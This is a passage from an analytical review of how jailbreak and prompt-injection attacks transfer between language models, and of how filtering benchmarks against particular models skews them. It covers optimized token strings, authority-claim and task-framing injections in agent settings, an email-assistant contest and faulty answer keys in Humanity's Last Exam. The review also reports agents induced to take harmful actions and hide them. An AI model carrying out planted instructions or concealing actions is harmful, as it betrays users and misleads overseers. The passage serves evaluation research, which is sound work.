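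There is good evidence of such overlap. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts ten times each on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They defined a prompt's strength as its average judge score over the ten replies.

They then measured how similarly two models represent ordinary text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts closest to it in each model's internal representation, then measured how much the two sets overlapped. The more similar the models, the better an attack prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair of very similar models had weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer.

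Angell and colleagues went on to make models more alike. In three pairs from different families, they trained one model on the other's answers to harmless requests. For Qwen 2.5 14B learning from Gemma 2 27B, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong against the trained model then worked better on the model it had learned from, although none of the copied answers had anything to do with harmful requests. This makes a shared cause more plausible than a correlation alone would, and it means that a family name is an imperfect guide to which models are related. (They count the best of ten replies as the measure of success on the target, so their transfer rates are higher than a single run would give.)

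### Token strings optimized on one model

Some automated attacks search for a string of tokens that changes a model's reply. The string usually looks like random words and symbols, and it may depend on small details of the model it was made for.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tests how well these strings transfer. The targets are agents, meaning models that can use tools, in a simulated setting with email, banking, travel and team chat. The attacks are indirect prompt injections, and they succeed only if the agent carries out the planted instruction.

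The team placed 15 tokens before the attacker's instruction and 15 after it. An algorithm then replaced tokens over 800 steps to make Qwen3-4B more likely to agree to the instruction. The team made some strings for a single task and others, called universal, to work across many tasks.

For the transfer test, they used 20 combinations of user task and attacker's task, and kept only the optimization runs whose strings had worked on Qwen3-4B at least once. They ran these on seven other models without changing them:

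| Model | Single-task strings | Universal strings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | each under 2% | each under 2% |

The strings kept much of their effect on other Qwen models but lost nearly all of it on models outside the family. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since the strings still worked on Qwen3-235B, which has almost 60 times as many parameters as the source model.

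Selection also affected these numbers, because the transfer tests used only strings that had worked on the source model, Qwen3-4B. On the full set of 80 task combinations, the two kinds of string succeeded against Qwen3-4B only 23.0% and 24.1% of the time. Testing transfer on successful attacks is reasonable, but the transfer rates would be lower across all the strings the algorithm produced. If the source rates come from the same runs used to choose which strings to keep, luck inflates those rates as well, and the drop to the other models looks steeper than it is.

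The attacker's instruction, which stays readable between the two strings, may also account for part of the success within the Qwen family. Without the strings, it worked on Qwen3-4B about 25% of the time in the team chat tasks and almost never in the email or travel tasks.

Hofer and colleagues used only one source model and note that optimizing against several at once might improve transfer. Jailbreak Distillation, by contrast, ranked attacks highly only if they worked on several reference models.

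### Why readable attacks may transfer differently

A readable attack relies on meaning. It might present a harmful request as research or as part of a story, which might work on any model that can interpret the text and is trained to be helpful. A token string can instead rely on how one model splits text into tokens and on the exact values of its parameters. Models from the same developer often share a tokenizer and may have learned similar parameters, which fits the Qwen results.

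Jailbreak Distillation provides weak evidence for the same conclusion. Of its four attack generators, the persuasion generator transferred best and appears to have had the least feedback from the reference models. The generator that used the target's probabilities transferred worst. But the generators differ in other ways, and the measured success of persuasion attacks depends heavily on the judge.

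A proper comparison would optimize readable attacks and token strings on the same source model, select them equally strictly, and run both unchanged on the same targets. Hofer and colleagues instead generated their readable attacks by running the tree-search method afresh against each target. These attacks succeeded against Qwen3-4B about 45% of the time and against GPT-5 less than 5% of the time, so GPT-5 is much harder to attack even when the attacker can adapt to it.

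Among the readable attacks, claims of authority and orders to drop the current task often worked on Qwen3-4B but rarely worked on GPT-5. The few readable attacks that succeeded on GPT-5 looked like ordinary content in a document, or like a step the agent had to complete for the user. A benchmark selected on Qwen3-4B could easily contain mostly authority claims and orders, and miss the kinds of attack that work on GPT-5.

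### Newer models

Most of the models in Jailbreak Distillation are from 2024 or early 2025, and its attack generators now succeed much less often on frontier models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran two of these generators on three Claude models. Tree search succeeded in 5.0% to 8.8% of attempts and persuasion in 0.4% to 7.6%. The study used new attacks and a stricter judging rule, which required four of five judges to agree, so its results don't show how often the 500 selected prompts would succeed, but they make a success rate near 80% on these models unlikely.

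*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a recent industry benchmark, also found weaker transfer. The researchers took known attacks and chose the settings that worked best on Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-7B. They did this for whole attack methods, a much weaker form of selection than picking individual prompts by success. On eight open models, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one.

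These levels are uncertain. In a check against human labels, the automatic judge flagged 37.9% of safe replies as unsafe and caught 83.6% of unsafe ones. With those error rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of any set of replies. It flagged only 18.65% of the replies given under attack, so its error rates on the benchmark must have differed from those on the labelled sample.

The unsafe rates by attack type fit the idea that framing matters more than readability alone. Role-play and templates had the highest rate, at 35.7%, followed by attacks that ask for the answer in a set structure, at 32.8%. Encodings, small changes to the text and direct orders to ignore the rules all fell between 12.0% and 14.9%, even though direct orders are readable.

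Maple and colleagues exclude from testing any model used to create or tune the attacks, because it could be at an "unfair disadvantage". They mistakenly tested one such model, Qwen2.5-7B, which had been used both to generate one attack and to choose the settings. They noticed the overlap only after testing, kept the model's score, and warned that the model may look less robust than it is.

Models related to those used to choose the attack settings weren't consistently more vulnerable. The three smaller models, which include Qwen2.5-7B and a Gemma model, became about 21 points less safe under attack on average. But Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose older relatives also helped to choose the settings, gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without one. They may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the altered requests, or the judge may have misread their replies. The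 published figures cover only eight models and don't include per-model results for each type of attack, so they can't be used to separate these explanations from an effect of model family.

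## Do attacks written by people against some models work on others?

Many attacks written against some models also work on others, though far fewer work on the strongest models. Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks from their competition on Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't part of it, and 16% succeeded. In another public contest, *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), success rates ranged from 22.8% to 58% on four models that players had never attacked. These two contests and the game run by Bazinska and colleagues produced three large collections of prompt injections written by people. Each team used a different rule to turn its collection into a test, and the rules affect which models look weak.

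### From contest to benchmark

Bazinska and colleagues had players attack ten mock applications, including a travel planner and a legal assistant. Each player attacked only one of seven models, assigned at random. Each application had three levels of defense: basic instructions, stronger instructions, and basic instructions plus a check in which the model judged its own reply. For each application and level, the team kept the seven successful attacks with the highest average score across all the models, for a total of 210 attacks.

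In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, players chose freely among 13 models with hidden names and could reuse an attack on another model. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to make an agent do something harmful and also keep the agent's reply from revealing it. The benchmark contains 2,679 attacks, sampled from those that succeeded at least once against at least one model, with up to nine for each model in each scenario.

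Abdelnabi and colleagues had players write emails meant to make a simulated email assistant send a message that its user hadn't asked for. The assistant ran on Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o mini, and its defenses included filters for incoming email and instructions to the model. The 839 players wrote 208,095 different emails. The team released them all and described several subsets, one of which contains the roughly 29,000 emails that made a model call the sending tool.

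| | Bazinska and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues | Abdelnabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in the contest | 7, assigned at random | 13, chosen by players | 2, chosen by players |
| Rule for keeping an attack | best average over all seven | beat one model, up to nine per model and scenario | triggered the tool at least once |
| Attacks kept | 210 | 2,679 | about 29,000 |
| Result counted | score from 0 to 1 | harmful action, usually also hidden | unauthorized tool call |

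### What the rules select

Averaging success rates over seven models favors attacks that work on many of them. An attack that works half the time on every model averages 0.5, while one that always works on a single model and never on the others averages 0.14, so it will rarely be selected.

Suppose a contest includes seven equally robust models and holds out an eighth, H. Players find 10 general attacks that each beat any of the eight models 60% of the time. For each contest model, they also find 20 specific attacks that each beat it 90% of the time and any other model 5% of the time. H has specific weaknesses too, but the players don't look for them.

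With enough repeated runs, the averaging rule scores the general attacks at about 0.6 and the specific ones at about 0.17. The seven highest-scoring attacks are all general, and they beat each model, including H, 60% of the time.

Now suppose the builders run all 150 attacks once on each contest model and pick one success at random for each model. They can expect 30 successes against each model, 18 of them from attacks specific to it. On fresh runs, the selected attacks succeed about 26% of the time against a contest model but only 16% of the time against H, which looks safer because players never studied it.

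Averaging gives the fairer comparison in this example, but it discards almost everything the players learned about individual models. A company that uses one of the seven would want to know about the attacks specific to it, since a real attacker can concentrate on that model. Attacks that work on all seven contest models, which date from 2024 and 2025, also may not work on other models, including later ones.

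Bazinska and colleagues applied a rule similar to the second one to their own data, keeping one attack for each combination of model, application and level. This also gives 210 attacks, and they report that most of the ranking stayed the same.

### Do the contest models score worse?

All seven contest models are also among the models that Bazinska and colleagues ranked, alongside more than 20 held-out ones. The two groups had similar vulnerability scores on average, where a lower score is safer. A table of models run with reasoning turned on includes three of the seven:

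| Contest model | Score | Held-out models from the same developer |
|---|---:|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.29 | Sonnet 4 (0.25), Opus 4.1 (0.27), Opus 4 (0.31) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.36 | 2.5 Flash (0.50), 2.5 Flash-Lite (0.53) |
| o4-mini | 0.40 | GPT-5 (0.28), GPT-5 mini (0.31), GPT-5 nano (0.38), gpt-oss-120b (0.44), gpt-oss-20b (0.45) |

These three come 6th, 9th and 11th out of 19. They average 0.35, against 0.39 for the 16 held-out models, a difference well within the noise for a group of three. They also make the contest models as a whole look better than they are, because two of the other four, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, scored worse than 0.44. Still, there's no sign that taking part in the contest made models score much worse.

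Bazinska and colleagues also recalculated the ranking after dropping, for each contest model, the attacks that players had written against it. The ranking didn't change, which they take as evidence that the benchmark isn't overfitted to those models. But on average this removes only 30 of the 210 attacks from a model's test, and the 210 were still selected using the results of all seven models. The check can detect an extra penalty from writing attacks against a model, but not a penalty from using that model's results to select attacks.

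The check may also have left out the held-out models. In a related test, the team had GPT-4.1 rewrite the attacks for ten new applications, then rewrite them again for the original ones. The resulting rankings correlated with the original ranking at 0.75 and 0.57, and the team notes that about 97% and 90% of random rankings would have a lower correlation. Those percentages fit a ranking of seven models. With 34 models, fewer than one random ranking in a thousand would reach 0.57.

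If those seven are the contest models, and the other checks used the same list, the checks show that the order within the group is fairly stable, but not whether the whole group ranks too low compared with models that took no part. The check with one attack per model has the same limit, since the example above predicts a gap between contest and held-out models rather than a new order among the contest models.

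When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the benchmark on each model, they included the attacks people had originally written against that model. This matters most for Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model. About 67 attacks, or 2.5%, worked on it. The benchmark contains 44 attacks originally written against Opus, and the team reports that attacks on Claude models worked again on the same model at least half the time. At least 22 of the 67 successes therefore came from attacks written against Opus. Without those 44 attacks, the success rate against Opus would be 1.7% or less.

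The benchmark also includes a close comparison between a contest model and a held-out one. Kimi K2 with thinking was in the contest and supplied 211 attacks. The version without thinking was held out but was more vulnerable, at 35% versus 30%. Any increase in vulnerability from being in the contest was evidently smaller than the reduction from thinking, or from whatever else differs between the two versions.

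### Attacks on strong models transfer further

How often an attack worked on other models depended heavily on which model it first worked on. The 44 attacks that first worked on Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. For attacks that first worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the range was 12% to 69%. Attacks that first worked on GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 succeeded more than 10% of the time on every model except Opus, where they succeeded 1% to 5% of the time. Attacks that first worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models, but 1% of the time on Sonnet and never on Opus.

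Attacks that people developed on a Qwen model worked no better against those two Claude models than the token strings that Hofer and colleagues optimized on a much smaller Qwen model worked against Sonnet. However, the human-written attacks kept much of their effect on weaker models from other developers.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks which overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. They may be right, but the same results could also occur if attacks differed only in strength and models only in resistance, much as in the model that Recht and colleagues sketched for ImageNet. An attack strong enough to beat Opus would then beat most other models, while one that barely beats Qwen would fail on Opus.

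The choice of scenarios could also exaggerate the pattern. Players broke Opus in only 13 of the main contest's 37 scenarios, but broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. If those 13 scenarios are easy to attack on any model, attacks that broke Opus will look unusually transferable. Comparing attacks within the same scenario would remove this problem, but it wouldn't show whether players had perfected an attack on easier models before trying it on Opus. The rules allowed this, and the team warns that it may inflate transfer.

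The sample is also small. With 44 attacks, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points, assuming the attacks are independent. They probably aren't, because the 50 most active players accounted for about 88% of the activity. One player wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group of near-copies, which share a template that presents the task as a simulation. The template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

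### When a robust model supplies few attacks

Without the limit of nine attacks per model and scenario, attacks on weak models would have dominated the benchmark even more. The contest produced roughly 1,670 successful attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 60 against Opus, a ratio of 28 to 1. The benchmark includes 344 and 44 of these, a ratio of about 8 to 1.

However, no sampling rule can add attacks that players didn't find. The benchmark has 337 attacks found against the three Claude models combined, fewer than against Gemini alone. A new model's score therefore depends mainly on attacks that worked on weaker models. If all 44 attacks found against Opus worked on the new model and no others did, the attack success rate would be 1.6%, and the model would look safer than Opus.

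If nobody broke a model in the contest, the benchmark would have no attacks written against it. The model could be very secure, or players could have given up and moved to easier ones. Either way, the benchmark would test it only with attacks written against other models, so a low score would be little evidence about its own weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the success rate of attacks on a model and the number of people who attacked it. This makes neglect less likely for the 13 models in their contest, though the number of attackers doesn't measure how hard they tried.

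The limit also discards information about how often each model failed. In the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the weakest model by a wide margin, with 8.5% of attempts against it succeeding. In the replay, 45% of attacks against it succeeded, somewhat better than Qwen3 VL (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%). Neither ranking is simply correct, because the contest rates depend on which players attacked which model and how, while the replay rates depend on which successes the team sampled.

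The public part of the benchmark will show much less transfer. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL but had not transferred to any closed model. Because the team chose them this way, these attacks should have a success rate near zero against those closed models, whatever the models' general robustness.

### Replaying emails on models outside the contest

Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed their emails without adapting them to the new models. The emails worked 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 22.8% on GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. On Meta SecAlign 70B, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, they worked 32% of the time.

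Three of these four models, GPT-4o and the two GPT-5 models, come from OpenAI, which also made GPT-4o mini, one of the two models that players attacked. GPT-4o is the larger version of that model. Only SecAlign comes from a developer with no model in the contest, so its 32% is the best evidence here of transfer between developers.

Splitting the results by the model each email was written for would make the 58% easier to interpret. Phi-3 often followed direct instructions, whereas GPT-4o mini usually failed only on emails that seemed to fit the assistant's task. If GPT-4o's failures come mostly from emails that had succeeded against GPT-4o mini, the 58% partly reflects weaknesses shared within a model family. The released data include the target model for every submission, so other researchers could check this.

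SecAlign's result is surprising because attacks against it succeeded less than 5% of the time on two older benchmarks, AgentDojo and SEP. Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that tests built from a few fixed templates miss the variety of attacks that people write. That's plausible, but selection could explain much of the difference.

Their account of the replay doesn't specify which subset of emails they used. It almost certainly consisted mostly of emails that had already worked, since only about 14% of the different emails ever triggered the tool in the contest. If the team replayed all 29,000 emails that had worked, and SecAlign would have resisted all the others, the attack success rate over the whole collection would be 4.5% (14% of 32%), about the same as on the older tests. The true figure could be much higher, because emails that failed in the contest may still work on SecAlign. Some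 of the emails weren't attacks, since players also sent harmless ones to probe the filters.

Selection is a less likely explanation for GPT-5's result. The same calculation puts its rate at 3.2% or more, while its highest rate on the earlier agent benchmarks was 0.2%. The reasoning settings may differ between those tests, but the emails seem to exploit weaknesses in GPT-5 that the templates did not.

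All these rates are for models without the contest's filters. In the first phase, the filters caught more than four in five of the submissions that triggered the tool. An attacker facing the complete system would need an email that both gets past the filter and fools the model. Fewer than 1% of first-phase submissions did both and also got the details of the message right.

Some of the emails also worked in other tasks. When Abdelnabi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same emails as a data file to analyze, 37% still worked. They then had a language model rewrite successful emails for new goals. The new versions got GPT-4o to upload a file 28% of the time and to delete calendar entries 45% of the time. The rewriting may have made the emails more or less effective, so the last two rates don't measure transfer alone.

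Newer models may resist old attacks better. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) found that machine-written attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. For human attacks, Abdelnabi and colleagues tested only whether the techniques still work. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 new emails based on a list of techniques from the contest, and 18% worked on GPT-5.4-mini but only 2% on GPT-5.2. Nobody refined these emails against either model, so the rates are a poor estimate of how often a determined attacker could succeed.

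### Why scores from the three collections don't match

GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini have similar vulnerability scores from Bazinska and colleagues (0.28 and 0.31), but attacks in the email replay succeeded about twice as often against GPT-5 mini (47%) as against GPT-5 (22.8%).

The public code for the *b3* benchmark, in Inspect Evals, gives partial credit, for example when a model reveals some of the hidden information an attack targeted, so a score of 0.28 doesn't mean that 28% of the attacks succeeded. At the level where the model judges its own reply, the score drops to zero if the judge flags the reply. The email replay counts any unauthorized tool call as a successful attack. The benchmark from Dziemian and colleagues usually counts an attack as successful only if the agent both takes the harmful action and conceals it, so an agent that takes the action and then mentions it to the user counts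 as having resisted.

The studies also used different reasoning settings. Bazinska and colleagues ran GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, the email replay used high effort, and Dziemian and colleagues turned thinking off for most models.

The collections also differ in which models the attacks first had to beat. Phi-3 and GPT-4o mini date from 2024, while the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both released in November 2025. The older models are easier to beat, so a 22.8% success rate on GPT-5 in one collection and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro in another don't show which model is safer.

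Comparisons within a collection are more reliable, because every model faces nearly the same attacks. Attacks succeeded 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro and 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, although players developed 344 of them on the older model, which may have raised its rate. Even if all 344 worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro, removing them would lower its rate only to 37%, while Gemini 3 Pro's rate on the remaining attacks could be at most about 18%. The newer model is clearly better at resisting attacks developed on other models, but none of those players could look for weaknesses in Gemini 3 Pro itself.

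## Do filtered items stay hard, and are they hard for the right reason?

Filtering keeps items that particular models failed. A stronger model may find the same items easy, and the earlier models may have failed some of them only because the answer key was wrong. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) used an exam for judges in Ukraine to test whether a filter built with one model also works for others.

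### An exam filtered against one model

The commission that selects Ukraine's judges publishes its question bank with official answers. Ovcharov extracted 11,990 four-option questions from it. One asks what a child under 14 may legally do alone. The correct option is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong option replaces "minor" with "various". The Civil Code uses the phrase with "minor", so a model that knows the code could choose correctly without seeing the question.

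The filter was meant to remove questions like this. It showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the four options without the question eight times, shuffled each time, and rejected any question that Haiku got right five or more times. A random guesser would reach that threshold on 2.7% of questions. Like AFLite, the filter targets shortcuts rather than difficulty.

Without seeing the questions, Haiku picked the right option 38.3% of the time, against 25% for chance. It was right in all eight orderings of the options on 1,419 questions, where chance predicts less than one such question. The filter kept 8,128 questions, or 68%. On a fresh run over these, with the options in their published order, Haiku scored 20.4%, so the shortcut was gone as measured by Haiku. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same set, also without seeing the questions.

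### Separating knowledge from habit

A score above 25% doesn't prove that a model can recognise the right option. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% because it answered A on 92% of the questions, and A is correct 29% of the time. Ovcharov therefore worked out what each model would earn from its position habits alone, and subtracted that from its score:

| Model | Score without the question | Expected from position habits | Excess (points) |
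|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4% | 24.3% | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Nova Pro | 23.2% | 24.6% | −1.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (filter model) | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

The other eleven held-out models had an excess between −1.2 and +1.6 points, so the filter worked for most models. On a sample of 200 rejected questions, Nova Pro scored 64.5% without seeing the question. Weighting the kept and rejected groups by size gives it about 36% on the whole bank, so filtering against Haiku removed everything Nova Pro could exploit. The same calculation gives GPT-5.6 about 60%, and filtering lowered its score by only nine points.

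The results with the question visible are similar. Haiku scored 80.5% on the rejected sample and 57.5% on a sample of 400 kept questions, and Sonnet 4.6 scored 90.5% and 74.0%. GPT-5.6 scored 96.0% and 95.8%. The filter made the exam much harder for the weaker models and no harder for the strongest one.

GPT-5.6 could have memorised the exam, which has been public since July 2024. Ovcharov checked other models for memorisation by hiding one wrong option and asking them to reproduce it. Examiners invent the wrong options, so a model can't work them out from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording on 8.6% of the questions tested and GPT-5.4 on 6.4%, so they may have seen some of the exam. But when the question was removed, neither model did better on the items it could reproduce than on the others. Gemini's advantage on those items could still be as high as 14 points, given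 the wide uncertainty, but they are so few that this would add only about one point to its overall score. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, but the check doesn't rule it out, because a model might remember right answers and forget wrong ones. The published results of the check don't include GPT-5.6.

An exam is supposed to test whether candidates can apply the law to a question, but GPT-5.6 picks the right answer about half the time without seeing the question. Recognising real law among the options does take some legal knowledge, and human lawyers might also do well on the options alone, but Ovcharov didn't test them.

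### Why the filter model scores below chance

Some of Haiku's drop below 25% could come from the cut-off itself. Suppose a model guesses at random, with a 25% chance on each of the eight trials. It averages two correct answers per question. The filter then deletes every question with five or more, which leaves 97.3% of them and trims the top of the distribution:

average correct per kept question = (1 × 0.267 + 2 × 0.311 + 3 × 0.208 + 4 × 0.087) ÷ 0.973 ≈ 1.91

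Each decimal is the chance of getting that many questions right. Truncation alone lowers a pure guesser's expected accuracy from 25% to 23.9% (1.91 divided by eight).

That figure applies to the eight trials used for filtering, and a guesser would score 25% on new ones. Haiku's 20.4% comes from a separate run, but that run isn't entirely independent of the filtering. Four options have 24 possible orders, so there was about a 29% chance that the published order was among the eight random ones. If it was, Haiku would nearly always repeat its earlier answer because of the setting it ran at. Allowing for this overlap, a guesser would score about 24.7%.

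The rest of the drop must come from stable preferences. Haiku never chose the right option in eight tries on 3,517 questions, about three times as many as chance predicts. It must have favored a wrong option on many of these, and the filter kept almost all of them. A score below chance is therefore a sign of selection, not evidence that the questions are clean.

The cut-off was also lenient. A question that Haiku could answer correctly half the time would still have had a 64% chance of staying in.

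### Does the test carry the filter model's signature?

If the kept questions are ones where Haiku prefers a wrong option, models that share its preferences should do worse on them. Ovcharov measured how often twelve models chose the same option as Haiku, and compared this with how much lower each model scored on the kept questions than on the rejected ones. The correlation was 0.892, but it falls to 0.577 without Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers depend little on what the options say. With eleven models left, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.87, so there may be no relationship.

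Some of the correlation may also follow from arithmetic. Haiku gets about 80% of the kept questions wrong, so a model that gets many of them right must often disagree with it, and will also show a smaller fall between the two groups. GPT-5.6 has both the lowest agreement with Haiku among these eleven models (35%) and the smallest fall (27 points).

Results from three weaker models hint more clearly that models share some of Haiku's preferences. Nova Pro, Nova 2 Lite and Gemma 3 12B all scored 1.2 to 1.4 points below what their position habits would earn, and the confidence intervals for these gaps exclude zero. Shared preferences would produce such gaps, whereas random guessing wouldn't. The covariance formula predicts this kind of penalty, although here it is tiny compared with GPT-5.6's advantage.

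Ovcharov used one exam and one filter model, and recommends filtering with several models from different developers. That would probably remove more of the leaks but leave a smaller test, and a later model could still find leaks that all the filter models missed.

### Repairing the options instead

Ovcharov also tried replacing the wrong options with correct answers to other questions, so that every option was real law. Sonnet 4.6's score without the question fell from 38.6% to 16.8% on 197 questions, while its score with the question fell only from 79.2% to 74.6%. Ovcharov dismisses this repair because someone could exploit a below-chance result by avoiding Sonnet's choice. That seems too harsh, since guessing among the other three options gives only 27.7%. A bigger concern is that the repair may not hold against a stronger model, since the published result is for Sonnet alone.

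Another legal benchmark, LEXam, avoids the problem through its format. In its 1,655 four-option questions from Swiss law exams, every option, such as "i and iii", refers to statements listed in the question, so the options alone contain no legal content for even a very capable model to recognise. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 both scored 22.8% without the question.

### How filters collect wrong answer keys

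A filter can also keep an item because the item's answer key is wrong. The reference model answers correctly but is marked wrong, so the item counts as hard.

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 questions in a pool have wrong answer keys. If the reference model fails all 50 and gets 90% of the other 950 right, it also fails 95 sound questions. The filter keeps the 145 questions the model failed, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5% in the pool to about 34% (50 ÷ 145) in the test.

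If w is the share of wrong keys in the pool and e is the model's error rate on sound questions, the general formula is:

share of wrong keys after filtering = w ÷ (w + (1 − w) × e)

The share grows as e shrinks, so better reference models make the problem worse:

| Reference model's accuracy on sound questions | Questions kept out of 1,000 | Share with wrong keys |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 430 | 12% |
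| 80% | 240 | 21% |
| 90% | 145 | 34% |
| 95% | 98 | 51% |
| 99% | 60 | 84% |

Requiring several models to fail has the same effect as using one better model, because the models rarely all miss the same sound question. If three models each got 90% of sound questions right and their errors were independent, only about one sound question in the pool would pass the filter, alongside the 50 bad ones. Real models share many errors, so more sound questions would pass in practice.

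Wrong keys also limit how high a model can score by answering correctly. On the 145 questions in the example, a model that answers everything correctly scores 66%. Any model that scores higher must be matching some of the wrong keys.

The assumption that the reference model fails every bad question is slightly too strong, since a model can make the same mistake as the person who wrote the answer key. If the reference model failed only 80% of the bad questions, they would make up 30% of the items left after filtering. Ambiguous questions should accumulate in much the same way, which may partly explain why people disagreed more about the items left after filtering in the experiments by Phang and colleagues.

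### Auditing Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a good place to look for this effect, because its builders tested every question on frontier models before experts reviewed it. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, says that reviewers weren't expected to verify each solution in full. A $500,000 prize fund rewarded the best questions, and a question could qualify only if the models failed it.

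In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that published research directly contradicted 29% (± 3.7 points) of the answers, according to a forum post that quotes the audit, *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025). One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the official answer is oganesson. Scientists have made only five atoms of oganesson and predict it would be a solid. A model that gives a more sensible answer, such as radon, is marked wrong, which helps the question pass the filter.

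FutureHouse blames the incentive to write questions that models get wrong, which it thinks led to "gotcha" questions. That may well have happened, but the arithmetic above would produce many bad questions even if every writer had been careful. If 18% of the roughly 13,000 questions that passed the model check were faulty, and faulty questions always passed, only about 3.3% of the 70,000 or so attempts would have to have been faulty. (This is a rough illustration, since a writer could attempt the same question several times and human reviewers later removed most of the 13,000.)

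A conflicting paper doesn't always prove an answer wrong, so The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* made the audit sound more definite than it was by describing the answers as incorrect or misleading. Phan and colleagues replied with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. When they counted a question as disputed if at least one reviewer dissented, the figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. They argue that some answers rest on laboratory experience or obscure papers, which a single reviewer can easily miss.

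*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions. It certified 668 as they stood, revised and certified another 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions corrected only the explanation or the notation, so it doesn't follow that nearly three-quarters of the exam is wrong. The paper reports accuracy separately for questions where the team changed the problem or the answer. We can work out that these questions make up about 26% of the text-only set by comparing the accuracy gains on them with the gains on the full set.

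| Review | Questions | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---:|
| FutureHouse | text-only chemistry and biology | published evidence contradicts the answer | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | biology, chemistry and health | experts disagree with the answer | 18% |
| Phan and colleagues | public set, from a sample of 200 | experts disagree with the answer | 15.4% |
| Zhai and colleagues | all text-only questions | problem or answer needed changes | about 26% |

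These numbers measure different things, but even the lowest is high for a test that people use to compare models a few points apart.

The scores after correction are consistent with the filter having collected these errors. Seven models scored between 8% and 20% on the questions with a changed problem or answer before the changes, and between 43% and 52% afterward. All seven then did better on these questions than on the corrected exam as a whole, by less than one point for Gemini 3 Pro and by 14 points for Grok 4.1. Many of these questions were apparently fairly easy and had looked hard because of a mistake.

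The corrected scores could be too high, though, if the human experts who made the final decisions leaned towards answers that AI models agreed on. Zhai and colleagues had frontier models attempt each question eight times as part of the checking, and models also suggested some of the repairs.

### How long did the questions stay hard?

In *Some Notes on Humanity's Last Exam*, sweenesm points out that DeepSeek-R1 came out after the deadline for prize submissions, so it screened few of the exam's questions, if any. It scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, while o1, the best of the four main models that screened the exam, scored 8.0% on the full set. The exam was therefore hard for at least one strong model that had little or no part in choosing its questions.

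Newer models scored higher on the benchmark. Phan and colleagues report 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25.3% for GPT-5. In early 2026, Zhai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 40.4% on the original text-only questions and 48.2% on the corrected version. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so these figures show only how quickly the benchmark lost its initial difficulty.

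Some of the rise could come from training on the questions, which are public. The builders keep a private set to check for this, and they list models released after the exam separately. But most of the rise probably reflects real progress, because a question that four models from 2024 couldn't answer isn't necessarily hard for later models.

The wrong keys will matter more as scores rise. When models score 5%, a few bad questions hardly affect the comparison. But if 15% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly will score about 85%, and scores near that ceiling will depend heavily on disputed questions. Phan and colleagues expect models to reach this limit and plan a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, for when they do.

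Correcting the exam didn't change the order of the seven models, apart from separating two that had tied. It did narrow the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 15.5 points to 11.8.

### Faulty rows in Tensor Trust

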